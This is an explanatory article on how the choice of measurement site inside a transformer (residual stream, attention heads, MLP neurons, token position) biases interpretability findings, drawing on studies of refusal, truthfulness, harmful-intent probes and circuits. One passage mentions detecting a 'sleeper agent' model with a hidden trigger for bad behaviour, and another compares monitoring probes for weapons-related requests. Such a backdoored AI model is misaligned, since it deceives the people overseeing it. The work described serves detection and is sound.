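# How the choice of measurement site inside a network biases conclusions about model cognition

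## The places in a transformer where activations can be read

A transformer language model predicts the next word of a text by passing vectors, which are long lists of numbers, through a stack of layers. The vectors it computes along the way are its activations. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside such models. They record some of the activations and try to infer what the model represents, such as whether it separates true sentences from false ones or recognises a dangerous request. Even a fairly small model has more than two thousand places where they can record activations for each word it processes, and different places can support different conclusions.

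In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied chat models that sometimes refuse harmless requests. They recorded activations at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, a few formatting tokens later. At each token they located a cluster of harmful requests that the model refused and a cluster of harmless requests that it answered, then checked which cluster the wrongly refused harmless requests were closer to. They found that these requests were closer to the harmless cluster at the end of the instruction but closer to the harmful cluster at the end of the prompt. Someone who measured only at the end of the instruction would therefore report that the model recognised the requests as harmless, while someone who measured only at the end of the prompt could report that it mistook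 them for harmful ones.

The two conflicting cluster readings came from the same models and prompts, a few tokens apart, and the one from the end of the prompt is probably mistaken. The post on *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* acknowledges that the clusters there might still reflect harmfulness, with the model misjudging some requests. To test this, the researchers took harmless instructions, appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, and pushed the model's activations along a chosen direction. The direction extracted at the end of the instruction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". The refusal direction, extracted at the end of the prompt, generally left the answer at "No", even though it makes the model refuse when the extra question is absent. So the activations at the end of the prompt seem mostly to track whether the model is about to refuse.

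### One token passing through one layer

The model starts by looking up a vector for each token, the embedding, which we can write h(0). Each layer l then adds two more vectors to it:

```
h(l) = h(l-1) + a(l) + m(l)
```

The residual stream h is a running sum with one vector per token. Each layer l adds its attention output a(l) and its MLP output m(l) to this sum. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that processes each token separately. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) unroll the recursion to show that h(l) equals the embedding plus every attention and MLP output up to layer l. At layer 20, the sum consists of the embedding and forty of these outputs. A researcher can read the sum or any one of the forty outputs.

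Attention is the only step that moves information from one token to another. It uses several heads in parallel. Each head computes a weight for the current token and every earlier one, takes a weighted average of short "value" vectors from those tokens, and multiplies the average by an output matrix to expand it to the width of the residual stream. The attention output a(l) is the sum of the heads' outputs. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) notes that the original implementation joins the heads' averages end to end and multiplies them by one large matrix, but that splitting this matrix by head gives the same result. We can therefore identify a single head's output, and each head has two readable vectors, a short one before its output matrix and a full-width one after it.

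The rest of the layer goes as follows, with every point where a researcher can take a reading marked on the right:

```
r(l) = h(l-1) + a(l)     <- residual stream, middle of the layer
x    = norm(r(l))        <- MLP input, after normalisation
p    = W_in x            <- before the nonlinearity
n    = f(p)              <- MLP activations (neurons)
m(l) = W_out n           <- MLP output
h(l) = r(l) + m(l)       <- residual stream, end of the layer
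```

The input matrix W_in makes the vector wider, usually by several times, and the nonlinearity f acts on each resulting number separately. The output matrix W_out returns the vector to the width of the residual stream. Llama models use a gated version, in which a further matrix W_gate produces another wide vector, and n = f(W_gate x) × (W_in x), multiplied number by number. Before W_in, the norm divides the vector by a measure of its overall size and then scales each coordinate by a learned factor. Normalisation alone can change what a measurement finds. The same kind of step comes before attention. Barez and colleagues leave normalisation out of their equations for simplicity, as do Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, but anyone who takes a reading still has to choose whether to take it before or after the norm.

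After the last layer, the model applies the final norm to h at the last token and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix to get one score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary.

Researchers take these readings with hooks. *The Hook System*, part of the documentation for the popular interpretability library TransformerLens, describes a hook point as a named spot in the model that normally passes its input through unchanged. The user can attach a function there that copies, edits or replaces the vector.

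### What it takes to name a site

A site is the exact place where someone reads an activation. Five coordinates define it: the component (residual stream, a single head, a whole attention block, an MLP), the point within that component, the layer, the token position, and whether the reading comes before or after normalisation. Zhao and colleagues' two sites differ only in token position.

Papers often omit a coordinate or give it a confusing name, and the resulting errors are hard to spot because many of the vectors have the same width. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists the hook name `blocks.{i}.attn.hook_out` twice, once for the residual stream after attention and once for the attention output. In the notation above, these are r(l) and a(l), which differ by everything the earlier layers contributed. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) reports a similar problem in vLLM,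 a program for serving models to many users. vLLM's Llama layers return a pair of vectors and leave the final addition to the next layer, so a hook that reads only the first vector gets m(l) instead of h(l). The code raises no error, and the probe is trained on the wrong vector.

Layer numbering also varies, so the same vector can have two names. Some researchers count the embedding as layer 0, so their layer 28 is h(28). TransformerLens numbers the first transformer block 0, so the residual stream entering its block 28 is h(28) and the stream leaving it is h(29). Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, tested how well activations in Google's Gemma-2-9B predict the intensity of pain described in a prompt. Attention and MLP outputs gave higher scores, but within the residual stream the best results at the final token were an R² of 0.652 for the stream entering layer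 11 and 0.652 for the stream leaving layer 10. Both scores come from the same vector, so the second is not additional evidence.

Token position matters most when a name spans several tokens. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) examines what models encode about places and historical figures by reading activations at the last token of each name. The tokenizer of Pythia-2.8B, one of the models it studies, splits 97% of the names into more than one token. For these names, the activation at layer 0 is only the embedding of the last token, and attention in later layers has to bring in information from the earlier ones.

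Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta that many of these studies use, gives a sense of scale. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the 8B model has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each (1,024 heads in all), a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide, and 14,336 neurons in every MLP. A configuration table in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) puts the width of a head at 128. For a single token that comes to:

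| Where the reading takes place | Numbers in each vector | Vectors per token |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream (embedding, then middle and end of each layer) | 4,096 | 65 |
| Residual stream after a norm, including the final norm | 4,096 | 65 |
| One head, before its output matrix | 128 | 1,024 |
| One head, after its output matrix | 4,096 | 1,024 |
| Attention output of a whole block | 4,096 | 32 |
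| MLP, after the input and gate matrices | 14,336 | 64 |
| MLP activations (neurons) | 14,336 | 32 |
| MLP output | 4,096 | 32 |

The total is 2,338 vectors per token, or 233,800 for a 100-token prompt, not counting the queries, keys and values inside each head. The model has 458,752 neurons.

That last figure depends on how one defines a neuron. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) lists the same model as having 33 layers and 4,096 neurons per layer. These numbers make sense if the embedding counts as a layer and each coordinate of the residual stream counts as a neuron. Ferrando and colleagues reserve "neuron" for a value after the MLP's nonlinearity and call other individual values "units" or "dimensions". Their usage is safer because a claim about "neurons in layer 16" could otherwise refer to either of two quite different vectors.

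### The instruments

A probe is a small classifier or regression that learns to predict some property from the activations at one site. Most probes are linear, meaning they compute a weighted sum of the coordinates. Since a flexible probe can succeed by memorising, Barez and colleagues recommend a control in which the same kind of probe trains on random labels. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus the control's accuracy on the random ones.

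Researchers often score a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Barez and colleagues describe a linear detector for a "sleeper agent", a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. The detector reads the residual stream at the final token and detects triggered prompts with an AUROC above 0.99.

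Activation patching replaces the activation at a site with its value from another input, then measures how the output changes. If the model's answer moves towards the answer it gives for the other input, the site carries information that affects the answer.

Steering adds a fixed vector to the activations at a site to change the model's behaviour. The vector is often the difference between the average activations on two kinds of prompt, such as harmful and harmless ones, and the experimenter can vary how much of it to add.

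The logit lens applies the model's final norm and unembedding to the residual stream at an earlier layer, as if the model ended there. The output is a ranking of tokens, which people read as the model's provisional prediction at that depth.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to express the activations at one site as a sum of a few learned features. An encoder turns the activation vector x into a much longer list of feature strengths, nearly all zero, and a decoder rebuilds x from them. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) describes a basic version in which training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength of the features. An SAE's features describe only the site it was trained on, such as layer 10.

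### Decodable and used

A property is decodable at a site if a specified kind of probe can predict it from the activations there. The property is used at that site if changing the information there changes the model's behaviour in the expected way, which can be tested by patching or steering.

The architecture alone shows that a probe can read information at a site where the model can no longer use it. After the last layer, only the vector at the final token is used to predict the next token. A probe might still read a variety of information from h(32) at earlier tokens, but that information can no longer affect the prediction.

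*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies vision transformers, which process pieces of an image as tokens, on a counting task. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the tokens that cover the objects, but patching those tokens doesn't change the prediction. In the middle layers, patching the object tokens flips the prediction, even though probes recover little about the count from them. A researcher who relied on probe accuracy would wrongly conclude that counting happens in the final layer.

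Bianco and Shiller's experiment gave less clear results, which may be more typical. Gemma had to pick 1, 2 or 3 to earn points, with a description of pain attached to option 3 or of pleasure to option 2. Linear probes at the final token separated pain prompts from pleasure prompts with an AUROC of 1.00 at every kind of site tested, starting in the first two layers. This result is weaker than it sounds because Bianco and Shiller scored the probes on the same templated prompts they had fitted them to, and simple word counts already reached 0.74. They then intervened on the residual stream at the end of layer 15. Overwriting it with the average pain or pleasure activation did not change the model's preference for 2 over 3, which stayed at 1.25 logits. Removing only the pain–pleasure direction lowered the preference by 0.125, and adding a very large amount of that direction raised it by 0.94.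 The overwriting result suggests that the model does not use the information there, while the other two suggest that it does a little, so a finding that information is used should name the intervention as well as the site.

Barez and colleagues note that when behaviour persists after some information is removed, the model may still rely on that information, because a redundant copy or another pathway can take over.

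A single site can also hold both information that a probe can decode and information that the model uses to answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) takes the last residual activation before the model answers, breaks it into SAE features, and ranks them twice, once by how much a probe relies on them and once by how strongly they affect the model's choice between "True" and "False". Many of the features the probe relies on have little effect on the choice, though a smaller set influences both the probe and the choice.

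### Where most studies look

Activations are usually read from the residual stream. Khatri calls it "the standard probing site", and recent work supports this. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) probes for word identity and inflection in the residual stream at every layer, at the last piece of the target word, and uses attention heads only as a side check. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) searches the residual stream first and covers attention and MLP outputs in a supplementary analysis. Some studies start from individual heads instead. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) reads three heads per model just before the output matrix, along with one residual site at a later layer. It gives the layer, head and token for each, which too few papers do.

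The residual stream is a sensible default site for reading activations because each block takes its input from it, so whatever one layer passes to a later one has to go through it. It also has the same width at every depth.

Researchers use a default site for SAEs partly to save compute, since each site needs its own SAE. He et al. count 128 possible training positions in Llama 3.1 8B, four at each of 32 layers: the residual stream, the attention output, the MLP output, and a variant that predicts the MLP's output from its input. They trained SAEs of two sizes at every position, 256 in total. Their comparison of earlier projects shows that such full coverage is unusual for large models. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet used the residual stream at the middle layer, and those for GPT-4 used it about five-sixths of the way through. A concept missing from either collection may have been easier to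 find at another depth.

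## Choosing between the residual stream and the outputs of attention and MLPs

The residual stream is a running sum, so a property that a probe finds in h(20) may have come from the embedding or from any block up to layer 20. A single block's output contains only what that block adds. If a probe finds the property in a(20), the vector that attention adds in layer 20 depends on that property. The residual stream may still hold the property when the probe finds nothing in a(20), if an earlier block wrote it and layer 20 did not change it.

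Information in the residual stream at a given layer may be newly written by that layer or inherited from earlier ones. In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) tried to find which blocks wrote an inherited signal. They gave Gemma-2-9B a text followed by a continuation and trained a linear probe on the residual stream at the last full stop to detect continuations that the text did not support. They then estimated how much each earlier block raised or lowered the score of a layer-10 probe by multiplying the block's output by the gradient of the score. The MLPs in layers 7 and 8 raised the score, layer 8 most of all, and the MLP in layer 9 lowered it strongly. The other MLPs contributed almost nothing, and the pattern was the same on three datasets. The signal seems to come mainly from layer 8, so the probe's success at layer 10 does not show that Gemma detects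 unsupported claims there.

This attribution has some problems. O'Neill and colleagues averaged over the 100 texts with the highest scores in each dataset. A block that raises the score equally for every text, supported or not, would look important in this average without helping to separate the two kinds. The paper also describes the signal as late-layer MLP activity, but Gemma-2-9B has 42 layers, so layers 7 to 9 are late only relative to a probe at layer 10. A probe at layer 20 has more blocks before it, and different ones might contribute most to its score. Finally, the contributions of individual heads were close to zero, with no stable pattern. Attention must still have mattered, because the vector at the full stop can only reflect the earlier text if attention carried information from that text to the full stop.

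The information that a component writes may already be present elsewhere in the model, or even in the same token's vector. An MLP's only input is r(l), the token's residual stream in the middle of the layer, so its output can't contain anything about the prompt that r(l) lacked. But it can make that information easier for a linear probe to detect. Attention, by contrast, can bring in information from other tokens that this token's vector never held.

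### A worked example

Suppose one attention head writes +1 along some direction when a statement is true and −1 when it is false, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. By the time a researcher reads the residual stream, other blocks have written along the same direction too, and the total noise there has a standard deviation of 2. A later MLP ignores whether the statement is true. If the noise follows a bell curve, the AUROC depends only on the gap between the two averages and the standard deviation (Φ is the cumulative normal distribution):

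```
AUROC = Φ( gap / (√2 × standard deviation) )

head output:        Φ( 2 / (1.414 × 0.5) ) = Φ(2.83) = 0.998
residual stream:    Φ( 2 / (1.414 × 2) )   = Φ(0.71) = 0.76
later MLP output:   Φ( 0 )                 = 0.5
```

The first two rows have the same signal size and differ only in noise. Yet a researcher who measured the attention head would report near-perfect separation of true and false statements, while one who measured the residual stream would find only weak separation. Someone who measured only the later MLP might conclude that the model doesn't represent truth at all.

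The figure of 0.76 applies to a probe that reads only this one direction. A full linear probe weighs every coordinate of the residual stream, so it can also cancel noise, but only noise that it can predict from other directions. If a single earlier block wrote all the extra noise, and wrote the same value along a second direction, the probe can subtract the second reading from the first. That leaves ±1 plus the head's own noise, and the AUROC returns to 0.998. If the second direction also has unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 1, the best possible subtraction gives an AUROC of about 0.92.

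The probe has to learn this subtraction from examples, and it may fail if it has few examples or if a penalty keeps its weights small. A low score in the residual stream can therefore mean that other content written there has obscured the signal, or just that the probe has not learned to subtract that content.

### Harmful intent

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) trains linear probes to flag conversations in which someone seeks help with chemical or biological weapons. It compares probes on the residual stream with probes on attention and MLP outputs in three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. For each kind of site, it joins the activations from all layers into one long vector per token, so the comparison doesn't depend on choosing a good layer.

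Their main metric is log-space AUROC, which plots the false-alarm rate on a logarithmic scale and covers only rates from 0.1% to 10%. It rewards a probe for catching harmful conversations while raising few false alarms. The differences from the residual stream, in percentage points, were:

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons, MLP outputs | +12 | +6.6 | +10.9 |
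| Biological weapons, better of the two components | +1.5 (attention) | +3.6 (MLP) | +2.4 (attention) |

He and colleagues conclude that attention and MLP activations "consistently" outperform the residual stream, by 7 to 12 points on the chemical test across several kinds of probe. The numbers above support a narrower claim, that MLP outputs have a large and repeated advantage on the chemical test. On the biological test the gaps are small, and comparing the better of the two components with the residual stream slightly favors the components. In Llama 3.1, attention beat the residual stream by 1.5 points and the MLP by 3.5, so the MLP was about 2 points below the residual stream. On the chemical test, attention trailed the MLP by as much as 9.8 points in one model, so its lead over the residual stream in that model can't have been much more than 2 points.

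It would be a mistake to infer that the residual stream lacks this information. Each MLP computed its output from the residual stream at the same token. And because these probes see every layer at once, they can recover what each layer wrote by subtraction:

```
h(l) - h(l-1) = a(l) + m(l)

w · (a(l) + m(l)) = w · h(l) - w · h(l-1)
```

Any linear probe with weights w on a layer's combined output is exactly equivalent to a probe on the residual stream that applies w to the stream after the layer and −w to the stream before it.

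Such a probe exists, but training may not find it. Neighbouring residual states are usually very similar, so a useful difference between them is small compared with the states themselves, and the probe may need large weights that nearly cancel to detect it. He and colleagues trained all their probes with a learning rate of 0.00005 and stopped when performance on validation data levelled off. Those settings may suit MLP outputs better than residual states. Tuning the learning rate for each site, or training a probe directly on the differences h(l) − h(l−1), would help show whether the site or the training is responsible.

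Subtraction recovers only the sum a(l) + m(l), not the two parts. If the MLP in some layer obscures what attention has just written, a linear probe on the attention output has an advantage that no choice of w can remove, unless the researcher also records the residual stream in the middle of the layer. Why the MLP probe works better may not matter to someone building a detector. The result can be a good reason to monitor MLP outputs even though it doesn't show where the model stores harmful intent.

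### Truthfulness

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained a separate probe on each attention head in LLaMA-7B to predict whether an answer was true. They used 5,918 question-and-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and read each head's short vector at the last token, before its output matrix was applied. The best head, in layer 14, reached 83.3% accuracy on held-out pairs, though this figure is slightly inflated because it is the best of about a thousand. Many other heads did no better than chance. Probing only one of those heads would have suggested that the model doesn't separate true answers from false ones, even though other heads in the same layer did so quite well.

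Li and colleagues also trained one probe on the combined outputs of all the heads. It reached 84.4% accuracy, only 1.1 points above the best single head, and compressing the inputs first made little difference. The heads probably carry much the same information about these answers, so a head with a high score is one of several places to read truthfulness, and removing it might change little.

In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared probes on the outputs of attention heads with probes on the residual stream. The probes had to separate correct from incorrect answers on kinds of task they had not been trained on. The researchers trained them on 4, 8 or 12 datasets, using LLaMA2-7b-chat, and tested them on eight datasets from three other kinds of task: sentence completion, short factual questions and summarisation. For each number of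 training datasets, the probes on head outputs did better by at least 3 percentage points. The paper's main head-based probes, trained on 41 datasets, reached about 70% accuracy on these tests, where guessing gives 50%.

Liu and colleagues found that probes did better on attention heads than on the residual stream, both with logistic regression and with mass-mean probes. Logistic regression can learn to cancel predictable noise. The mass-mean probe uses the direction from the average incorrect activation to the average correct one and doesn't cancel noise, so in the worked example it would do worse in the residual stream. But heads also did better with logistic regression, which suggests that the mass-mean probe's weakness isn't the whole explanation.

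However, the probes on heads could use more sites than the probes on the residual stream. For the heads, Liu and colleagues first trained a preliminary probe on each of the model's 1,024 heads, ranked the heads by accuracy on each training dataset, and joined the best ones. They allowed up to 40 heads per dataset when training on 4 datasets, 20 when training on 8, and 10 when training on 12. For the residual stream, they allowed one layer per dataset. With 4 datasets, the final probe could therefore use up to 160 heads or up to 4 layers.

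It is hard to say how much this mattered. In the main experiments, one or two heads per dataset usually worked best, so being able to use dozens may have helped little. Choosing from 1,024 heads instead of 32 layers probably helped more. Liu and colleagues made these choices using only the training tasks, so selection on the test data can't explain the heads' higher score on new tasks. The result supports the claim that well-chosen heads gave better detectors than well-chosen layers in this model, but it doesn't show that the residual stream holds less information about truth.

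A more recent comparison mostly went the other way. Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, trained probes to detect wrong answers in five models, reading activations at the end of each answer. One linear probe used the single best head, which they chose on validation data. Another used the residual stream after the last layer. A third probe, a small transformer, read the residual stream at every layer. These are the AUROC scores, as percentages averaged over three question-answering and reasoning datasets, for probes that Suresh and colleagues trained and tested on the models' most likely answers:

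| Model | Best single head | Residual stream, last layer | Residual stream, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 64.0 | 77.7 | 78.1 |
| Alpaca 7B | 81.2 | 85.2 | 86.6 |
| Vicuna 7B | 78.0 | 88.4 | 88.5 |
| Gemma 2B | 73.5 | 70.2 | 72.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.6 | 66.1 | 68.1 |

The last-layer residual stream beat the best head in three of the five models, by between 4 and 14 points. This comparison is also uneven. Suresh and colleagues could choose the best head but always used the last layer for the residual stream, which favours the head. The residual stream benefits from its size, since in Llama 7B it supplies 4,096 numbers and a single head supplies 128. Adding the other layers improved on the last layer alone in every model, though some of that gain may come from the more flexible probe.

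Liu and colleagues combined many heads and tested their probes on unfamiliar tasks, while Suresh and colleagues used one head and tested their probes on the same datasets they had trained on. Either difference could explain why the ranking changed. Neither study establishes that truthfulness is in the attention heads.

### The intensity of pain and pleasure

The pain and pleasure experiment with Gemma-2-9B shows that the size of a gap between components can depend on the token. Bianco and Shiller read four sites in each of the first 16 layers: the residual stream entering the layer, the residual stream leaving it, the attention output and the MLP output. Probes told pain from pleasure perfectly at all four, but they predicted the stated intensity, on a scale from 1 to 10, better at some than at others. The scores below are R², the share of the variation in intensity that the regression accounts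 for, at the best layer for each kind of site:

| | Residual stream | Attention output | MLP output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain, final token | 0.652 | 0.800 | 0.696 |
| Pain, best of the last five tokens | 0.711 | 0.814 | 0.743 |
| Pleasure, final token | 0.641 | 0.825 | 0.808 |
| Pleasure, best of the last five tokens | 0.813 | 0.870 | 0.847 |

For pleasure, the attention output leads the residual stream by 0.184 at the final token. The lead shrinks to 0.057 when the researcher can choose among the last five tokens, because the residual stream does much better one token earlier. Most of this gap between components therefore depends on the choice of token. For pain, the lead shrinks less, from 0.148 to 0.103.

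Even these smaller gaps are uncertain. Bianco and Shiller again tested on the prompts they had fitted to, which contain only ten numerical intensities of each kind. An unpenalized regression with thousands of inputs could fit so few cases perfectly at almost any site, so the R² values depend partly on how well the penalty on large weights suits each site's activations. Intensity was easier to fit from attention and MLP outputs on these prompts, but the results don't show whether a probe would predict new prompts better from those sites.

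### What SAEs find at different components

The choice of component also affects which features an SAE learns. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with the same settings on the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output of the fourth layer of GPT-2 small. They then ran 1,112 pairs of sentences through the model, where both sentences in a pair contain the same word, such as "space". The word has the same meaning in both sentences in half the pairs and different meanings in the other half, such as outer space and a gap between teeth. Ideally, the SAE's strongest feature at that word changes only when the meaning changes.

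The SAEs on the residual stream and the MLP output had higher F1 scores than the attention SAE, which means a shared top feature was better at identifying the pairs with the same meaning. The attention SAE had much higher specificity, the share of different-meaning pairs in which the top feature changed. This is probably because the residual stream at "space" still includes the word's embedding, which is identical in both sentences, so its strongest feature may respond to the word regardless of meaning. The attention output at that token comes mostly from the surrounding sentence.

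Minegishi and colleagues take the high specificity as evidence that attention helps the model distinguish meanings. It may, but this result is weak evidence for that because, as they note, an SAE that activates at random gets the highest possible specificity, since its top feature nearly always changes. We would expect high specificity and a low F1 score if the attention SAE's top feature changed with every new sentence, whatever the word meant. Using one sparsity penalty for all three sites could also contribute, since the same penalty has a stronger effect where activations are small.

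In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found that SAEs trained on attention layers learned hundreds of "induction features", which track repeated sequences. In "blackboard: shared black", one such feature activates on the second "black" because "board" followed the first, and it makes "board" a more likely next token. They knew of no such features in earlier SAEs trained on MLPs, so they hypothesised that induction features are unique to attention. Even if they are right, the information is also in the residual stream, because attention immediately adds its output there. Finding no induction features in an SAE trained on an MLP is therefore not evidence that the model lacks them.

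Kissane and colleagues concatenated the attention heads' vectors from before the output matrix and trained their SAEs on the result. They expected the same features after the matrix, since that step is linear, but by then the model has added the heads' outputs together. Using the vectors from before the matrix let them estimate how much each head contributes to a feature. They also estimated that at least 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small have several unrelated roles. A head that scores well on truthfulness may well have other roles, so calling it "the truthfulness head" would be misleading.

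### Which question calls for which site

To claim that a model lacks some information, a researcher should look in the residual stream, at several layers and tokens, with a carefully tuned probe. A single block or head at chance isn't enough, because the information may have gone around it. For positive claims, the best site depends on the question:

| Question | Where to read | What a good score supports |
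|---|---|---|
| Is the property available to later layers at this token? | Residual stream at the end of a layer | The property is decodable by that layer. An earlier one may have written it. |
| Does this block write the property? | The block's output, with the residual stream entering the layer as a baseline | The block's output carries the property. It is new at this token only if the baseline lacks it. |
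| Which earlier blocks wrote it? | Residual stream first, then the earlier blocks' outputs | Those blocks contributed to this probe's score at this layer. |
| Which head brings it from other tokens? | Each head separately, before its output matrix | The property is decodable from that head, and perhaps from others too. |
| Which site makes the best detector? | All of them, with an equal choice of layers and separate tuning | One site gave the best detector on held-out data. Other sites may hold the same information. |

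## Reading inside the MLP: neurons before and after the nonlinearity, and the output

Researchers read three vectors that an MLP computes for each token: the neurons before the nonlinearity (the pre-activations, p = W_in x), the neurons after it (the MLP activations, n), and the MLP output, m(l) = W_out n. Although these vectors are only one or two operations apart, the choice between them has affected whether researchers consider neurons worth studying and what they think a model does when it adds two numbers.

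The steps into and out of the neurons are linear, which limits what a linear probe can gain from them. A linear probe with weights w on p gives exactly the same scores as a probe with weights W_inᵀw on x, so a linear probe can read nothing from p that it couldn't read from x, the MLP's normalised input. The nonlinearity can make more information available to a linear probe. Suppose x contains two numbers a and b, each +1 or −1. No weighted sum of them shows whether they are equal. But if one neuron computes max(0, a + b) and another computes max(0, −a − b), their activations add up to 2 when a and b are equal and to 0 when they differ, so a linear probe on n can detect equality even though a linear probe on p can't.

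The output matrix can only lose information. In Llama 3.1 8B it turns 14,336 numbers into 4,096, so at least 10,240 independent directions in the space of neuron activations have no effect on the MLP output. A probe on n may find a property along one of these directions and score well, although no later layer receives it. (Patching a direction in n can mislead for a related reason.)

### Why the neuron axes are special

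A basis is a choice of axes for describing a vector. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls a basis privileged when something in the architecture, such as an activation function, makes its axes special and so may encourage features to line up with them.

A small example shows why the nonlinearity has this effect. If two neurons have pre-activations (1, −1), the nonlinearity max(0, z) gives activations (1, 0). Rotating the pre-activations by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 0), which the nonlinearity leaves unchanged. Rotating back then gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0), so the rotation has changed what the network computes.

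The residual stream has no nonlinearity that acts on each coordinate separately. In Llama, we could fold the norms' learned factors into the matrices that read from or write to the stream, then rotate the stream and rotate those matrices to compensate. The model would make the same predictions, but every coordinate of the stream would have a new meaning. The same goes for MLP outputs, which have the same axes as the stream. So the 500th coordinate of the MLP output may be an arbitrary mixture, whereas it makes sense to ask what the 500th neuron in a layer responds to. Ferrando and colleagues give this as the reason individual neurons are more likely to be meaningful.

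Two recent papers differ on how arbitrary the residual coordinates are. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) finds privileged axes in the MLP and attention branches of transformers but none in the residual stream, and warns that tests on residual coordinates will miss them. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) finds that similar patterns of tuning recur along single residual coordinates in independently trained language models, though the effect is subtler than in vision networks. It suggests that a coordinate may inherit its tuning from a few MLP neurons that write strongly to it. If so, neurons and residual coordinates differ in degree, but the difference is still large enough to matter in the experiments below.

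*Toy Models of Superposition* points out that features often fail to line up with the neurons even in a privileged basis, where the architecture encourages them to.

### From one neuron to thousands of output coordinates

Each neuron has its own column in W_out, which is a vector as wide as the residual stream. The MLP output is the sum of these columns, each multiplied by its neuron's activation:

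```
m(l) = n_1 w_1 + n_2 w_2 + ... + n_14336 w_14336
```

If a single neuron is active, n contains one non-zero number, but m(l) contains up to 4,096 of them. If the neuron's column spreads its weight evenly, any 100 output coordinates hold only about 2% of the column's squared length, so describing the neuron's effect in output coordinates takes thousands of them. Each output coordinate also adds up contributions from all 14,336 neurons. We therefore expect a mechanism that involves a few neurons to look diffuse at the MLP output.

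### Subject-verb agreement

Many interpretability researchers consider neurons a poor unit of analysis because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which is one reason they train SAEs. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual comparison between neurons and SAE features was unfair to neurons. Earlier work on circuits had used the coordinates of the MLP output as its "neurons". The same confusion of terms led one paper to count 4,096 neurons per layer in Llama, and here it affected a scientific conclusion.

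A circuit is a small set of a model's units that accounts for its behaviour on some task. Arora and colleagues looked for circuits behind subject-verb agreement in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. They used an existing benchmark of four sentence templates, which pairs each unfinished sentence with a version whose subject has the other number. The model should prefer "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent". Harder templates put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". They measured behaviour by the logit difference, which is the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the wrong one.

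For each kind of site, the researchers estimated how much each unit contributes to this difference, using 300 sentence pairs per template. Their first method, integrated gradients, moves a unit's activation in small steps from its value on one sentence to its value on the paired sentence and averages the gradient of the logit difference along the way. They kept the highest-scoring units as the circuit and tested it on 40 new pairs.

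The test replaces activations outside the circuit with their averages over a dataset, which is called mean ablation. If D is the average logit difference, the two measures of a circuit are:

```
faithfulness = (D[circuit only]    - D[nothing]) / (D[whole model] - D[nothing])
completeness = (D[all but circuit] - D[nothing]) / (D[whole model] - D[nothing])
```

The "nothing" baseline sets every unit at that kind of site to its average value. Suppose the logit difference is 5 for the whole model, 0 with everything ablated, 4.5 with only the circuit intact, and 0.5 with only the circuit ablated. Faithfulness is then 0.9 and completeness is 0.1. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness, so a lower completeness score is better, despite the name.

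With integrated gradients, circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs with similar scores, even though there are 3.5 times as many activations to search through. Because W_out is linear, averaging all the neurons and then applying W_out gives the same vector as averaging the outputs directly. The full model and the empty circuit are therefore the same at both sites, and the only difference is the set of axes, which determines which units a researcher can keep.

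Arora and colleagues then switched to a better attribution method, RelP. For each input, it treats the attention weights, the divisors in the norms and part of the MLP nonlinearity as constants, which makes the rest of the model simple enough to score every unit in one backward pass. They still tested the resulting circuits on the original model. With RelP, about 200 neurons, counted separately at each token position, gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, which closed the remaining gap with SAEs trained on MLP outputs. RelP also improved the circuits of MLP outputs, so the factor of 100 found with integrated gradients may not hold for other methods.

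The advantage of MLP activations over outputs extends beyond Llama and the paired design. Circuits found using activations were also roughly 100 times smaller in Gemma-2-2B, and substantially smaller in Gemma-2-9B. In Llama, they were still much smaller when the attribution method used only the original sentences. However, all of these tests use the same four templates, and agreement is a fairly simple behaviour.

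The choice of site also changed where in the model the circuit seemed to be. The highest-scoring units in the MLP outputs were heavily concentrated in the last two layers, while those in the MLP activations were spread much more evenly across layers. A researcher who looked only at outputs could conclude that Llama computes agreement just before it answers, and would miss neurons in the middle layers that respond to plural nouns.

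### A small circuit may still be hard to understand

These results concern the size of circuits, but SAEs were meant to make units easier to interpret. A circuit of 200 neurons could match an SAE circuit in size even if its neurons are still hard to interpret.

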